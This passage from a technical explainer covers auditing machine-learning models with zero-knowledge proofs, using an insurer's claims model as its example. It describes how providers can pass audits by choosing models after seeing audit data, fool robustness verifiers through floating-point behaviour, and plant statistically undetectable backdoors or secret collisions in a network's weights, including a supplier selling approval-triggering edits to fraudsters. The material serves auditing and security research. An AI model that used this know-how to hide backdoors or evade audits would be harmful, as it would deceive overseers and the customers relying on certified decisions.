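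The evidence for neural networks is preliminary, and the effect was smaller. On an employment dataset, accuracy averaged 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on other data.

An additional proof that the provider had trained the model correctly would not have exposed the problem. Two standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not expose it either.

Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes and found six of them at least partly vulnerable. In three, the provider chooses the data that the guarantee depends on. The other three are vulnerable if the audit uses a public dataset, which their designers suggest doing.

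The error lies in the definition of security. Knowledge soundness concerns a fixed statement, here the commitment and S, and guarantees that the committed model does well on S, however the provider arrived at that model. What the auditor wants to know is the true error:

err(h) = the probability that h decides a random claim from the population wrongly

The result on S is good evidence about err(h) only if S had no influence on the choice of h. If a model's true error is above 70%, the chance that it gets fewer than 1% of 1,000 newly drawn claims wrong is below 10^−400. The decision trees passed anyway because the provider chose them after seeing the audit data.

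### Committing before sampling

No finite sample can reliably distinguish a true error of 5% from one of 5.01%, so a workable definition of security needs some slack. Luck and colleagues add a margin δ to the threshold t and use three conditions:

- The desired property is err(h) ≤ t.
- The test on the sample is error(h, S) ≤ t + δ.
- The guarantee after a successful audit is err(h) ≤ t + 2δ.

With t = 5% and δ = 1%, the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 6% on the sample. If the sample is large enough, a model with a true error of at most 5% almost always passes, and one with a true error above 7% almost always fails. Formally, an extractor must be able to use any successful prover to obtain a committed model that satisfies the guarantee, except with small probability.

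To meet this definition, the parties only have to change the order of the audit:

1. The insurer commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n claims independently from the population and sends them to the insurer.
3. The insurer proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on those claims.

A short commitment has many possible openings, so a dishonest insurer might pick one after seeing the claims. Statistics and the soundness of the proof are therefore not enough for the guarantee, as they would be if the commitment determined a single model. To address this, the security proof extracts a model twice, using two independent samples. If the two models differ, they are two openings of one commitment, which contradicts binding. If they are the same, the model has passed a test on claims that the auditor drew after the model was known, which a bad model rarely does. Because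 this argument uses binding, the claim about the population also depends on a hardness assumption.

The new order also makes audits more expensive. The insurer sees the claims during the audit, so the auditor can't use them again for the next model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting fresh data regularly, auditing customers' queries continuously, or using secure multiparty computation, which lets the parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. The insurer's own past claims are a poor choice because the insurer already knows them. The auditor could wait for claims that arise after the commitment, or take claims from other insurers, though their customers may be different.

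Fresh samples don't fix every kind of certificate. For example, a certificate of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can influence a trained model, depends on training data that the provider chooses. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record so that the provider can prove where the data came from, but they leave an efficient and secure version to future work.

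### How many fresh claims an audit needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a random sample makes a model look better than it is. Let p be the model's true error, and let Xᵢ be 1 if the model decides the i-th claim wrongly and 0 otherwise. The audit overstates the accuracy by at least ε if the average of the Xᵢ is at most p − ε. The probability of this is at most e^(−2nε²), for the following reasons:

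1. Write Dᵢ = p − Xᵢ. The audit overstates the accuracy by at least ε when D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nε.
2. For any s > 0, this is the same as saying that e^(s(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) is at least e^(snε). The probability that a positive random number reaches a given value is at most its average divided by that value.
3. The auditor drew the claims independently, after the insurer had fixed the model, so the average of the product e^(sD₁) · … · e^(sDₙ) is the product of the averages. Each Dᵢ averages zero and has a range of length 1, and a standard lemma then bounds each average by e^(s²/8).
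4. The probability is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of 2 percentage points and a probability of one in a million, the auditor needs

n = ln(1,000,000) / (2 · 0.02²) = 13.8155 / 0.0008 ≈ 17,270

fresh claims. Luck and colleagues use the two-sided version of the inequality, which also covers samples that make the model look worse, and which would require 18,136.

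The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the model. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the sample to about 69,000 claims, while lowering the probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the sample. If the insurer can keep submitting new models until one passes, the chances add up, so 100 attempts could raise a one-in-a-million probability to one in ten thousand.

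Proving 17,270 outputs separately would take a server more than four days at zkGPT's reported 21.8 seconds per run of GPT-2.

The reliability of a demographic parity audit depends on the number of sampled claims from the smaller group. Luck and colleagues bound the probability of error by 4e^(−2kδ²), where k is that number, and a successful audit guarantees a true gap of at most t + 4δ. With δ = 1% and an error probability of one in a thousand, k must be about 41,500. If the smaller group submits 5% of all claims, the auditor would need a simple random sample of about 830,000 claims, but can avoid this by sampling each group separately.

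Even a large sample says little about rare failures. If the model fails badly on one claim in a million, the chance that none of the 17,270 claims triggers the failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^17,270 ≈ 98.3%

The auditor would need about three million claims for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. A failure this rare may be tolerable if the claims that trigger it arise only by accident, but someone who knows about the failure, or planted it, can trigger it at will.

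### Fairness without a separate audit sample

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes OATH, a framework that also checks fairness on the queries customers actually submit. It works with any model that produces a score and compares it with a threshold, provided there is a way to prove the model's outputs.

The provider first adjusts its model to satisfy a fairness metric on a calibration dataset, then proves that the model satisfies it. During deployment, the auditor collects commitments to customers' queries and to the model's predictions. The provider can later prove that the predictions are fair and that they came from the certified model.

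Demographic parity suits this arrangement because it doesn't require anyone to know the correct decisions. If the provider chooses the calibration data, the initial certificate has the weakness described above, but Luck and colleagues note that the auditor can fall back on the customers' queries. This assumes that the provider, the customers and the auditor do not collude. It also covers only queries customers have already made, so some customers may suffer unfair decisions before the auditor notices.

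*FairZK* (2025) measures fairness from the model's weights and aggregate information about the inputs, without using a dataset. One of the quantities it proves is the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A layer with a small spectral norm can't turn a small difference between two inputs into a large one. The reported proof for a model with 47 million parameters took 343 seconds. The provider has no audit data to learn in advance, but the auditor has to trust the aggregate information and accept this measure instead of a fairness gap counted directly from data.

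### Robustness and bound propagation

A customer might want to know whether a slightly different repair estimate would have changed the decision. A model h is locally robust at an input x* with radius ε if

h(x) = h(x*) for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

where ‖x − x*‖ can be the straight-line distance or the largest change in any single feature. One counterexample refutes robustness, but no number of successful tests can prove it if the region contains infinitely many inputs.

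Programs called verifiers try to prove a network's robustness from its weights. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if it confirms robustness only when the network is robust, and complete if it confirms robustness whenever the network is robust.

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer. Suppose a small network takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and computes

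u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
score = u − v − 1

It approves a claim if the score is not negative. For the claim (5, 2), u is 7, v is 3 and the score is 3. Now let each feature change by up to 1:

1. x₁ lies between 4 and 6, and x₂ between 1 and 3.
2. u therefore lies between 5 and 9, and v between 1 and 5.
3. The score lies between 5 − 5 − 1 = −1 and 9 − 1 − 1 = 7.

The range includes negative scores, so the method can't confirm that the decision is robust, even though it is. For u to be 5, x₁ must be 4, and for v to be 5, x₁ must be 6, so u and v can't both be 5 at once.

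Symbolic bound propagation keeps track of such connections by passing formulas through the network. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the region, so the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 2x₂ − 1, which is at least 1. If a ReLU's input can be positive or negative, no single linear formula describes its output, so the method uses linear upper and lower bounds. Each approximation loses some precision, and in a deep network the losses can make the final range too wide to be useful.

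An exact verifier can instead consider both cases for every undecided ReLU, but 50 undecided ReLUs give 2^50 combinations. Guy Katz and others showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. ReLUs can imitate logic gates, so checking whether any input in a region changes the decision can be as hard as checking whether a logical formula can be satisfied. This is a worst-case result, and verifiers handle many small networks well.

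The hardness also matters for zero-knowledge proofs, since a prover needs a witness of manageable size. A single input can disprove robustness, but complexity theorists believe that some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness. When bound propagation succeeds, its calculation can serve as the proof. The calculation consists of additions, multiplications and comparisons, so the insurer can prove in zero knowledge that it was done correctly, without revealing the weights.

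### FairProof: a fairness certificate for one customer

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses a robustness method to certify individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same decision. Each customer's certificate includes a radius ε and guarantees the same decision for anyone whose non-sensitive features lie within that distance of the customer's, whatever their sex, race or other sensitive features.

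To reduce fairness to robustness, the provider fixes the sensitive features at one combination of values and calculates the robustness radius, which is how far the other features can move before the decision changes. It repeats the calculation for every combination and reports the smallest radius. This is the fairness radius only if the customer also gets the same decision under every combination. Without that condition, a model that decided by sex alone could appear fair, because its radii could be large for both men and women.

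In a ReLU network, each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs corresponds to a region with flat faces, and the network is linear inside that region. The method's search starts in the customer's region and repeatedly examines the nearest unexplored face, moving into the region behind it, until it reaches a face where the decision changes. In the small network above, the score near (5, 2) is 2x₂ − 1, so the decision changes at x₂ = 0.5, a distance of 1.5. The nearest face between regions is the line x₁ = x₂, about 2.1 away, so the search ends immediately with a radius of 1.5.

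Calculating the exact distance to a face would require solving an optimisation program, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Yadav and colleagues instead calculate the distance to the infinite plane that contains the face. This takes only simple arithmetic and never overstates the distance, so the certified radius is a lower bound. The bound may be loose, so a small radius does not necessarily mean that the model is unfair.

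The provider doesn't have to prove the whole search from scratch. It proves the following facts about the regions that the search visited:

1. The starting region contains the customer's data and belongs to the committed network.
2. The distances to the faces are correct.
3. Each new region belongs to the network, and its pattern differs from the previous one in a single ReLU.
4. The search classified each face correctly as a decision boundary or not. At a boundary between two decisions, their scores are equal.
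5. The search always took the nearest face next.

It also proves that it reported the smallest radius and the correct decision. The proof reveals how many faces the search examined but nothing else about the weights.

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on networks with two hidden layers, with at most eight units in the first and four in the second. On a dataset of German loan applications, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to generate without parallel computation, and was 43.5 kilobytes. The one-off preparation covers every region, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Yadav and colleagues accept that the method may be impractical for very large models, and suggest certifying only the final layers.

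Because the certificate concerns the customer's own data, it doesn't depend on an audit dataset. But it provides no assurance before deployment, as Luck and colleagues point out. It also doesn't show that the decision was right, since a model that denied every claim would have an unlimited radius for every customer.

### Certificates and floating-point arithmetic

Robustness verifiers usually analyse a network as if it used exact real numbers instead of floating-point arithmetic. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed that an attack exploiting rounding could make a supposedly complete verifier wrongly certify networks. The verifier's calculations contained rounding errors, and it failed with all three of the optimisation programs they tried. A tiny change to the network's weights defeated that particular attack.

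Szász and colleagues found that even if the verifier makes no rounding errors, a certificate can be correct for the network in exact arithmetic but false for the deployed one. They built versions of a handwritten-digit classifier that behave differently in different computing environments. One was 98.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor with the software library PyTorch, was 0.11% accurate when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

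All eight verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested failed to detect the bad behaviour of a precision-sensitive network. The verifiers also failed on a network designed to respond to rare orders of addition, although this network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested.

These networks were deliberately constructed, so the results don't show that ordinary trained networks vary this much. But an audit has to allow for a dishonest provider, who could choose both the network and the environment. Bound propagation can still give a reliable certificate if the environment is deterministic and the verifier follows its exact precision, rounding and order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst case, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

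They mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible solution. The integer networks in many zero-knowledge proofs have a similar advantage, because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. A robustness certificate for the integer network then applies to the customer's decision if it accounts for the rounding steps and the insurer uses that network.

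### Properties without an agreed predicate

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs as evidence in audits under laws such as the EU's AI Act. The proofs cover "well-defined computational statements", and the auditor then judges whether the company complies with the law. Some legal requirements can't be expressed as such statements. For example, the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and that oversight depends on how a company's staff work as well as on the model.

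Harmlessness in conversation is a property of the model's behaviour, but there is no agreed predicate for it. Suppose the insurer also runs a chatbot that answers questions about claims. An auditor can label past claims before testing a claims model, but each chatbot reply is new text that somebody must judge afterwards, and reasonable people may disagree. The insurer could prove that a second model, acting as a judge, rated 99% of the replies harmless, but this would not prove that those replies were harmless, because the judge can make mistakes.

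Sampling is also harder to interpret, because users who want harmful replies will look for prompts that work and share them, so later conversations may not resemble the sample. There is no obvious region of similar inputs to certify either, because two requests with the same meaning may have no words in common, and changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous.

The auditor could still send new prompts after the insurer has committed to the chatbot. The insurer would prove that the committed model generated the replies, and the auditor would ask people to judge whether those replies were harmful.

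## Lattice hardness inside a neural network

An audit on fresh claims can miss a rare failure that somebody planted, so an auditor may also ask to inspect the weights. For some networks, even full access to the weights does not help, because finding the failure would mean solving a lattice problem. That problem is in the model's first layer, whereas the hard problems in earlier sections protected commitments to a model and proofs about it.

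Suppose the insurer wants to detect when customers submit the same damage photograph twice. Each photograph has 100 by 100 grey pixels, or n = 10,000 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The network's first layer multiplies them by a fixed random matrix with m = 100 rows. Later layers turn the 100 results into an embedding, a list of numbers that the insurer compares between photographs. There are 256^10,000 possible photographs, so some pairs of different photographs must produce almost the same 100 numbers. Security depends on whether anyone can find such a pair.

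### The symmetric perceptron problem

Subtracting one photograph from the other turns this into a problem about a single vector. In its simplest form, the symmetric perceptron problem, the solver receives a matrix A with m rows and n columns. The entries are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The task is to find a vector x, with every entry equal to 1 or −1, such that

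every entry of Ax lies between −κ√n and κ√n.

If someone picks x without looking at A, each entry of Ax typically has size √n. κ therefore measures how much smaller than usual the result has to be.

With a single row, this is the number balancing problem, also called number partitioning. For A = (0.62, −1.31, 0.48, 1.20), the best choice of signs is x = (1, 1, −1, 1), which gives 0.62 − 1.31 − 0.48 + 1.20 = 0.03. Adding this x to any input barely changes the output. For example, the inputs (5, 5, 5, 5) and (6, 6, 4, 6) give 4.95 and 4.98.

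The limits on x make the problem difficult. If fractions were allowed, (1.31, 0.62, 0, 0) would give exactly zero, and if large whole numbers were allowed, so would (131, 62, 0, 0). Elimination finds such solutions whenever there are fewer than n rows.

The problem closely resembles the short integer solution problem (SIS):

| | SIS | Symmetric perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of A | Random integers modulo q | Random real numbers |
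| Allowed x | Nonzero integer vectors of limited length | Vectors of 1s and −1s, or in a variant, nonzero vectors of integers from −B to B |
| Condition | Ax is zero modulo q | Ax is nearly zero |
| Strictness | A larger q is stricter | A smaller κ is stricter |
| Solutions with tiny entries exist | If 1/q is above about 2^(−n/m) | If κ is above about 2^(−n/m) |

Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, convert SIS directly into the real-number problem. They divide the entries of a SIS matrix A by q, which gives multiples of 1/q between 0 and 1, and add a little random noise to fill the gaps between them. A solver for the real-number problem then returns a small x for which Ax is small modulo q, which solves a noisy version of SIS.

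### Solutions that exist and solutions that algorithms find

The existence threshold follows from a short count. For small κ, a fixed x satisfies the condition for one row with probability about 0.8κ, and for all m rows with probability (0.8κ)^m. There are 2^n possible vectors, so the average number of solutions is

2^n · (0.8κ)^m

which exceeds 1 when κ is above about 1.25 · 2^(−n/m). Several groups have proved that the threshold is sharp, so solutions almost always exist above it and almost never below it. For the insurer's matrix, it is about 10^−30.

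Efficient algorithms do far worse. The best known, from the mathematicians Nikhil Bansal and Joel Spencer, reaches about √(m/n). *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that goes through the columns of A one at a time, adding each to a running total or subtracting it, whichever leaves the total shorter.

Let L be the length of the total. Adding a column increases L² by about m on average, and choosing the better sign reduces L² by about 1.6L. These balance when L is about 0.63m, regardless of the number of columns. With random signs, the length would be about √(mn). For the insurer's matrix, the method reduces the length from 1,000 to about 63, or κ = 0.06. Solutions exist with κ as small as 10^−30, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one with κ much below 0.06.

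The gap in number balancing is similar. Solutions exist down to about 2^−n, and Narendra Karmarkar and Richard Karp published the best efficient method in 1982. It repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. In the example above, the sizes 1.31, 1.20, 0.62 and 0.48 become 0.62, 0.48 and 0.11, then 0.14 and 0.11, and finally 0.03. This is the best possible answer for that list, but on long lists the method only reaches about 2^(−c(log n)²) for some constant c. For 10,000 numbers and c = 1, it reaches about 2^−177, while solutions exist down to about 2^−10,000.

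### Hardness from worst-case lattice problems

The failure of known algorithms is only weak evidence of hardness, since a better one might exist. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan give stronger evidence by showing what a better algorithm would imply. If an efficient algorithm reached κ = (m/n)^c with non-negligible probability, for some constant c above 1/2, it would yield efficient algorithms for approximating the hardest instances of standard lattice problems in m dimensions to within a factor that is a fixed power of m. If those lattice problems are hard, Bansal and Spencer's exponent of 1/2 is the best possible. Other researchers had conjectured this in 2022.

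The proof adapts Ajtai's theorem. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the attacker rounded the lattice points 37, 52 and 14 to cell numbers to get a SIS problem. Without rounding, their positions as fractions of the known vector 100 are 0.37, 0.52 and 0.14. The combination (−2, 1, 1) of these positions gives −0.08, which is nearly zero, and multiplying by 100 gives the shorter lattice vector −8. The closer the solver's combination is to zero, the shorter the new vector.

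Vafa and Vaikuntanathan show that no efficient algorithm for number balancing reaches 2^(−(log n)^(3+ε)) for any ε > 0, assuming that approximating lattice problems takes nearly as long as the best known algorithms need. Karmarkar and Karp's method has an exponent of about (log n)², so a better method may still exist between these two levels.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the perceptron result to vectors with integer entries from −B to B, which covers differences between photographs when B is 255. They measure the ratio of the length of Ax to the length of x. Efficient algorithms reach a ratio of about √(m/n)/B, and reaching one well below 1/(B√n) is hard if lattice problems are hard. For the insurer's matrix, 1/(B√n) is 0.01 when B = 1.

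The evidence of hardness between the two bounds comes from the overlap gap property, which means that sets of good solutions never contain vectors at certain angles to one another. This defeats many algorithms whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. The researchers use the property to rule out a class of methods that process one column at a time, including their own, but it doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm.

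All of these theorems are asymptotic. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof requires n to be at least a certain power of m, and they leave open the case where n is only a fixed multiple of m. At m = 100, the theorems also give no practical assurance, because they relate collisions to lattices in 100 dimensions, where sieving takes about 2^(0.292 · 100), or 2^29, operations, which a computer can do in a few seconds. Collisions in the insurer's matrix may still be hard to find, but the evidence for that has to come from testing direct attacks. The first layer would need many hundreds of rows before the theorems gave much practical assurance.

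### Random projections and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Engineers use random matrices to compress data because these matrices roughly preserve distances. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved the underlying result in 1984. In its usual modern form, a random Gaussian matrix A with m rows compresses each point in a fixed set S to m numbers. If m is at least a constant times log|S|/ε², then with good probability, dividing the compressed distances by √m gives every original distance to within a factor of 1 ± ε. With 100 rows, a single distance typically changes by about 7%.

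The lemma applies only to points chosen without knowledge of A. Anyone who knows A can use Gaussian elimination to find two points that are far apart but have the same image. The coordinates of these points are arbitrary fractions or huge whole numbers, unlike those of digital photographs. Collisions still exist when the coordinates are bounded whole numbers, but finding one means solving the symmetric perceptron problem or its variant. Within the hard range, therefore, no one with limited computing power can find two inputs that a published random projection brings much too close together.

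This makes the projection useful in cryptography. Bogdanov and colleagues show that rounding its output gives a collision-resistant hash function that also roughly preserves distances. If their algorithm is the best possible and the inputs consist of zeros and ones, the distortion (the factor by which the hash can misrepresent relative distances) can be as low as about n/m. For the insurer's matrix this is 100, which is also the ratio between the largest and smallest possible distances, so the guarantee would be meaningless. It becomes meaningful when m is well above √n.

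An honestly generated network of this kind therefore contains collisions that nobody, including its trainer, can find, but a dishonest trainer can construct the network so that they know one.

### A secret collision in the first layer

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this is possible for networks that meet three conditions:

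1. The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n Gaussian matrix A with fewer rows than columns, and training never changes it.
2. The remaining layers together form a bi-Lipschitz function g. This means that there are positive constants a and b with a‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ b‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The trainer chooses A together with a secret vector z of 1s and −1s such that Az is almost zero. The rest of the training is unchanged. For every input x, the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. Changing each pixel by 1 is invisible, but the trainer can also add 20z or 50z. The output difference grows in proportion but remains tiny.

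The upper bound in the second condition prevents the later layers from magnifying the small difference Az, so the secret works on the whole network. The lower bound ensures that if someone without the secret finds two inputs whose outputs differ by at most δ, their first-layer results differ by at most δ/a. Subtracting the inputs then gives a vector that A maps close to zero, and finding such a vector is the hard problem. Without the lower bound, outsiders might easily find collisions in the later layers. For example, an ordinary ReLU maps both −3 and −5 to zero, while a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, maps them to −0.03 and −0.05. The later matrices can't compress either, because a compressing matrix maps some nonzero vectors to zero.

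Bogdanov and colleagues measure the advantage by the backdoor's strength. This is the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference that the trainer's own pairs produce. Above 1, the secret gives the trainer something that no efficient outsider has. Their theorem guarantees two things, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- The total variation distance between the honest and the altered network is at most √(m/n). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and here it covers the complete description of the network, with every weight.
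- The strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · b/a), if standard lattice problems are hard.

The first guarantee is statistical and needs no hardness assumption. If the honest network would pass an audit with probability 99%, the altered one passes with probability at least 99% minus the statistical distance between the two, whether the audit measures accuracy, fairness or robustness. A zero-knowledge proof of the audit result would be sound for either network.

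For the insurer's sizes, the strength formula gives about 10^27 divided by b/a. Each leaky ReLU layer with slope 0.01 can multiply b/a by 100, so the guaranteed advantage would vanish after about 14 such layers, even if all the later matrices preserved distances perfectly.

### Why the number of solutions controls detection

Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not expose the secret by trying all 2^10,000 vectors, because honest matrices have solutions too. If κ is twice the existence threshold, a matrix with 100 rows has about 2^100 solutions on average. The auditor would find the trainer's z among them but could not tell that anyone had planted it.

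The only statistical trace is that some matrices become more likely than they should be. A matrix with twice as many solutions fits twice as many possible secrets, so a dishonest trainer is twice as likely to end up with it. Suppose there were only three matrices, with 1, 2 and 3 solutions. An honest trainer picks each with probability 1/3, while a dishonest one gets them with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so the total variation distance is 1/6. If the matrices had 99, 100 and 101 solutions, the distance would be only 1/300.

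In general, let N be the number of solutions of a random matrix, and let μ be the average of N. The altered distribution multiplies each matrix's probability by N/μ. Its total variation distance from the original distribution is therefore half the average of |N/μ − 1|, which is at most ½√v, where v is the variance of N/μ.

The estimate of v uses two random vectors x and y of 1s and −1s, whose dot product divided by n is ρ. If every entry of Ax is tiny, the entries of Ay are somewhat more likely to all be tiny too. Over m rows, this probability rises by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(−m/2). Since ρ² averages 1/n, the factor is typically about 1 + m/(2n), which makes v about m/(2n).

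This rough calculation leaves out the rare pairs that are nearly equal or nearly opposite. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the contribution of these pairs and prove that the distance is at most a constant times √((m/n) · log(n/m)), apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as m grows. They find it surprising that almost all the fluctuation comes from pairs nearly at right angles. Each such pair contributes very little, but they vastly outnumber every other kind.

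In SIS, the corresponding count varies much less because, modulo q, knowing Ax reveals almost nothing about Ay for a different y. Over the real numbers, similar inputs have similar outputs, which makes random projections useful but also means that planting leaves evidence.

### Detection with 10,000 inputs and 100 rows

For the insurer's network, √(m/n) is 0.1. The logarithmic factor raises the proven bound to about 0.2, up to an unspecified constant. The rough calculation above gives at most about 0.035.

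One simple test comes close to that limit. The auditor sums the squares of A's million entries. For an honest matrix, the sum averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. For an altered matrix, it averages about 999,900, because each row has almost no component in the direction of z. An auditor who flags every matrix whose sum is below 999,950 will flag about 51.4% of altered matrices and 48.6% of honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this kind of test always has an advantage on the order of √(m/n), so their upper bound is tight up to a logarithmic factor.

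An auditor who inspects one network therefore learns almost nothing. But cryptographers normally require a negligible distance, and √(m/n) is not negligible. To bring it down to 2^−40, the first layer would need about 10^26 columns. The evidence also accumulates across networks. If a provider released 800 networks, each with its own altered matrix, the combined sum of squares would be about two standard deviations too low, which is enough to raise suspicion.

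### Experiments with clothing images and collision searches

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer compresses the 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The later layers use leaky ReLUs with slope 0.01, and a training penalty keeps their matrices close to distance-preserving. The network produces embeddings instead of class labels because a final layer with ten outputs would have to compress its input.

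A linear classifier that uses these embeddings recognises about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with about 84% for purely linear models. Making the images greyer to leave room for adding multiples of z lowered the accuracy to about 86.5%. In one example, the embeddings of an ankle boot and its altered version are much closer than those of two different ankle boots.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for this demonstration. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57, and the strength formula gives about 0.02 before the later layers reduce it further. The researchers report that they can bring the embeddings orders of magnitude closer, depending on how much statistical undetectability they require. They leave the exact total variation distance for such a network to future work.

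Another experiment tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with 100 columns. Three algorithms searched for vectors whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. One picked the shortest column, another used the column-by-column method, and the third rounded an exact solution with fractional entries.

| Rows | Planted secret | Best result of the three algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 · 10^−10 | 0.03 |
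| 20 | 2.6 · 10^−10 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 · 10^−10 | 0.13 |

The planted secrets were 190 to 390 million times better, and Bogdanov and colleagues put the strength at roughly 10^9. But these secrets lie far below the existence threshold, which is about 10^−3 for 10 rows. An honest matrix would almost never have such a solution, so anyone who found one would know that somebody had planted it. The researchers think that efficient tests may still be unable to distinguish the altered matrices from honest ones, but they have no proof. A matrix with 30 rows passed a standard check for normally distributed entries, but this is weak evidence because the check does not test the relation between A and z.

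Lattice reduction is the more serious threat, and the researchers barely tested it. With up to 50 columns, LLL failed to find the secret as long as κ was at least 10^(−m/3), which is 10^−5 for m = 15 rows. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL at larger sizes, but this is doubtful because lattice software can use as many digits as needed. When κ is this small, the secret corresponds to an unusually short vector in a 100-dimensional lattice, and the sieving estimate for that dimension is again only about 2^29 operations. The instances in the table may therefore be easy to break with stronger tools.

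### Proving authorship with two queries

An honest trainer can use the same secret to prove who made a network. In a dispute, the trainer reveals z, and anyone can run the network on the zero vector and z without seeing the weights. If the outputs are almost equal, the claim succeeds. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else can efficiently produce a z that passes, even with a full copy of the network.

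Revealing z works as proof only once, because everyone who has seen it can then make the same claim. The trainer can instead prove in zero knowledge that they know a vector that passes the test. Such proofs are often slow for general statements, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect them to be practical here because the statement only involves running the network on two inputs.

For the insurer, this would complement a commitment, which links decisions to particular weights. The secret links those weights to whoever generated the first layer, but the proof does not show who trained the other layers or when.

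The theorem covers only the network as its trainer released it, and a thief could alter the network. If the thief adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every entry of A, the entries of Az grow to about a tenth of their usual size. z is then no better than a vector that anyone could find with the column-by-column method. The thief might have to retrain the later layers to recover accuracy, but the proof of authorship would be gone. The same noise would remove a malicious secret, as would replacing the first layer with a matrix that the trainer did not choose. Proofs of training would have to address how a trainer can prove that it chose random numbers honestly.

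### How well the conditions match models in use

The condition on inputs is the easiest to meet. Pixels are already whole numbers from 0 to 255, and other data has limited precision on a computer. Random feature methods, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, use a fixed random first layer, but most large networks train all their layers. Language models look up a learned vector for each token, and image classifiers usually begin with small learned filters that don't compress the image. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that their result extends to other compressing matrices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's hardness proof already covers entries drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, but a learned matrix isn't random in either sense.

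The bi-Lipschitz condition excludes most classifiers, because ordinary ReLUs, pooling layers (which summarise groups of values) and final layers with few outputs all merge different inputs. Researchers have often limited how much a network can magnify differences (the upper bound) to make it more robust, but they rarely require it to keep all inputs apart (the lower bound). A trainer could still plant a secret in a classifier that violates only the lower bound and use it to produce collisions, but this would give the trainer little advantage, since anyone can find two photographs that the classifier labels alike.

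Number formats are another obstacle, because the theorem assumes that weights can have as many digits as the calculation needs, while many networks store them in 16 bits. Rounding the insurer's matrix to 16 bits typically changes each weight by about 0.001. Over 10,000 weights, these errors add up to about 0.1 in each entry of Az, which is a thousandth of the usual size instead of 10^−30 times that size. The secret would then be only about 60 times better than what the column-by-column method finds.

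The secret also gives its owner limited control. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that collisions could cause false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. But z is a random pattern, so adding a multiple of it to a photograph looks like adding static. The trainer can make a photograph of a car match a copy with static added, but the theorem gives the trainer no way to make a photograph of an undamaged car match one of a dented car. It is an open question whether a trainer can plant stronger forms of control with the same statistical guarantee.

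## Undetectable backdoors and the limits of inspecting weights

The secret collision in the previous section makes two inputs look alike to a network, but its owner can't choose the network's output, as other constructions allow. Suppose the insurer buys its claims model from a supplier that secretly charges fraudsters to tell them which digits of a claim to alter so that the model approves it. Testing the model on fresh claims would almost certainly miss this backdoor. The insurer has all the weights and would like to certify that they contain no backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some kinds of model no efficient inspection can do this.

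### Three strengths of undetectability

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model h̃ and produces a secret key. The other takes the key and an input x, and returns a nearby input x′ for which h̃ makes the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if h̃ looks like a model h trained by the honest algorithm that the insurer ordered.

To make this precise, let an inspector D receive either h or h̃ and output 1 if it suspects a backdoor. Its advantage is

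|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

where the probabilities cover the random choices in training and inspection. Undetectability has three strengths, depending on the inspector:

- **Query access.** D can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Every efficient D must have a negligible advantage. Cryptographers call this black-box undetectability.
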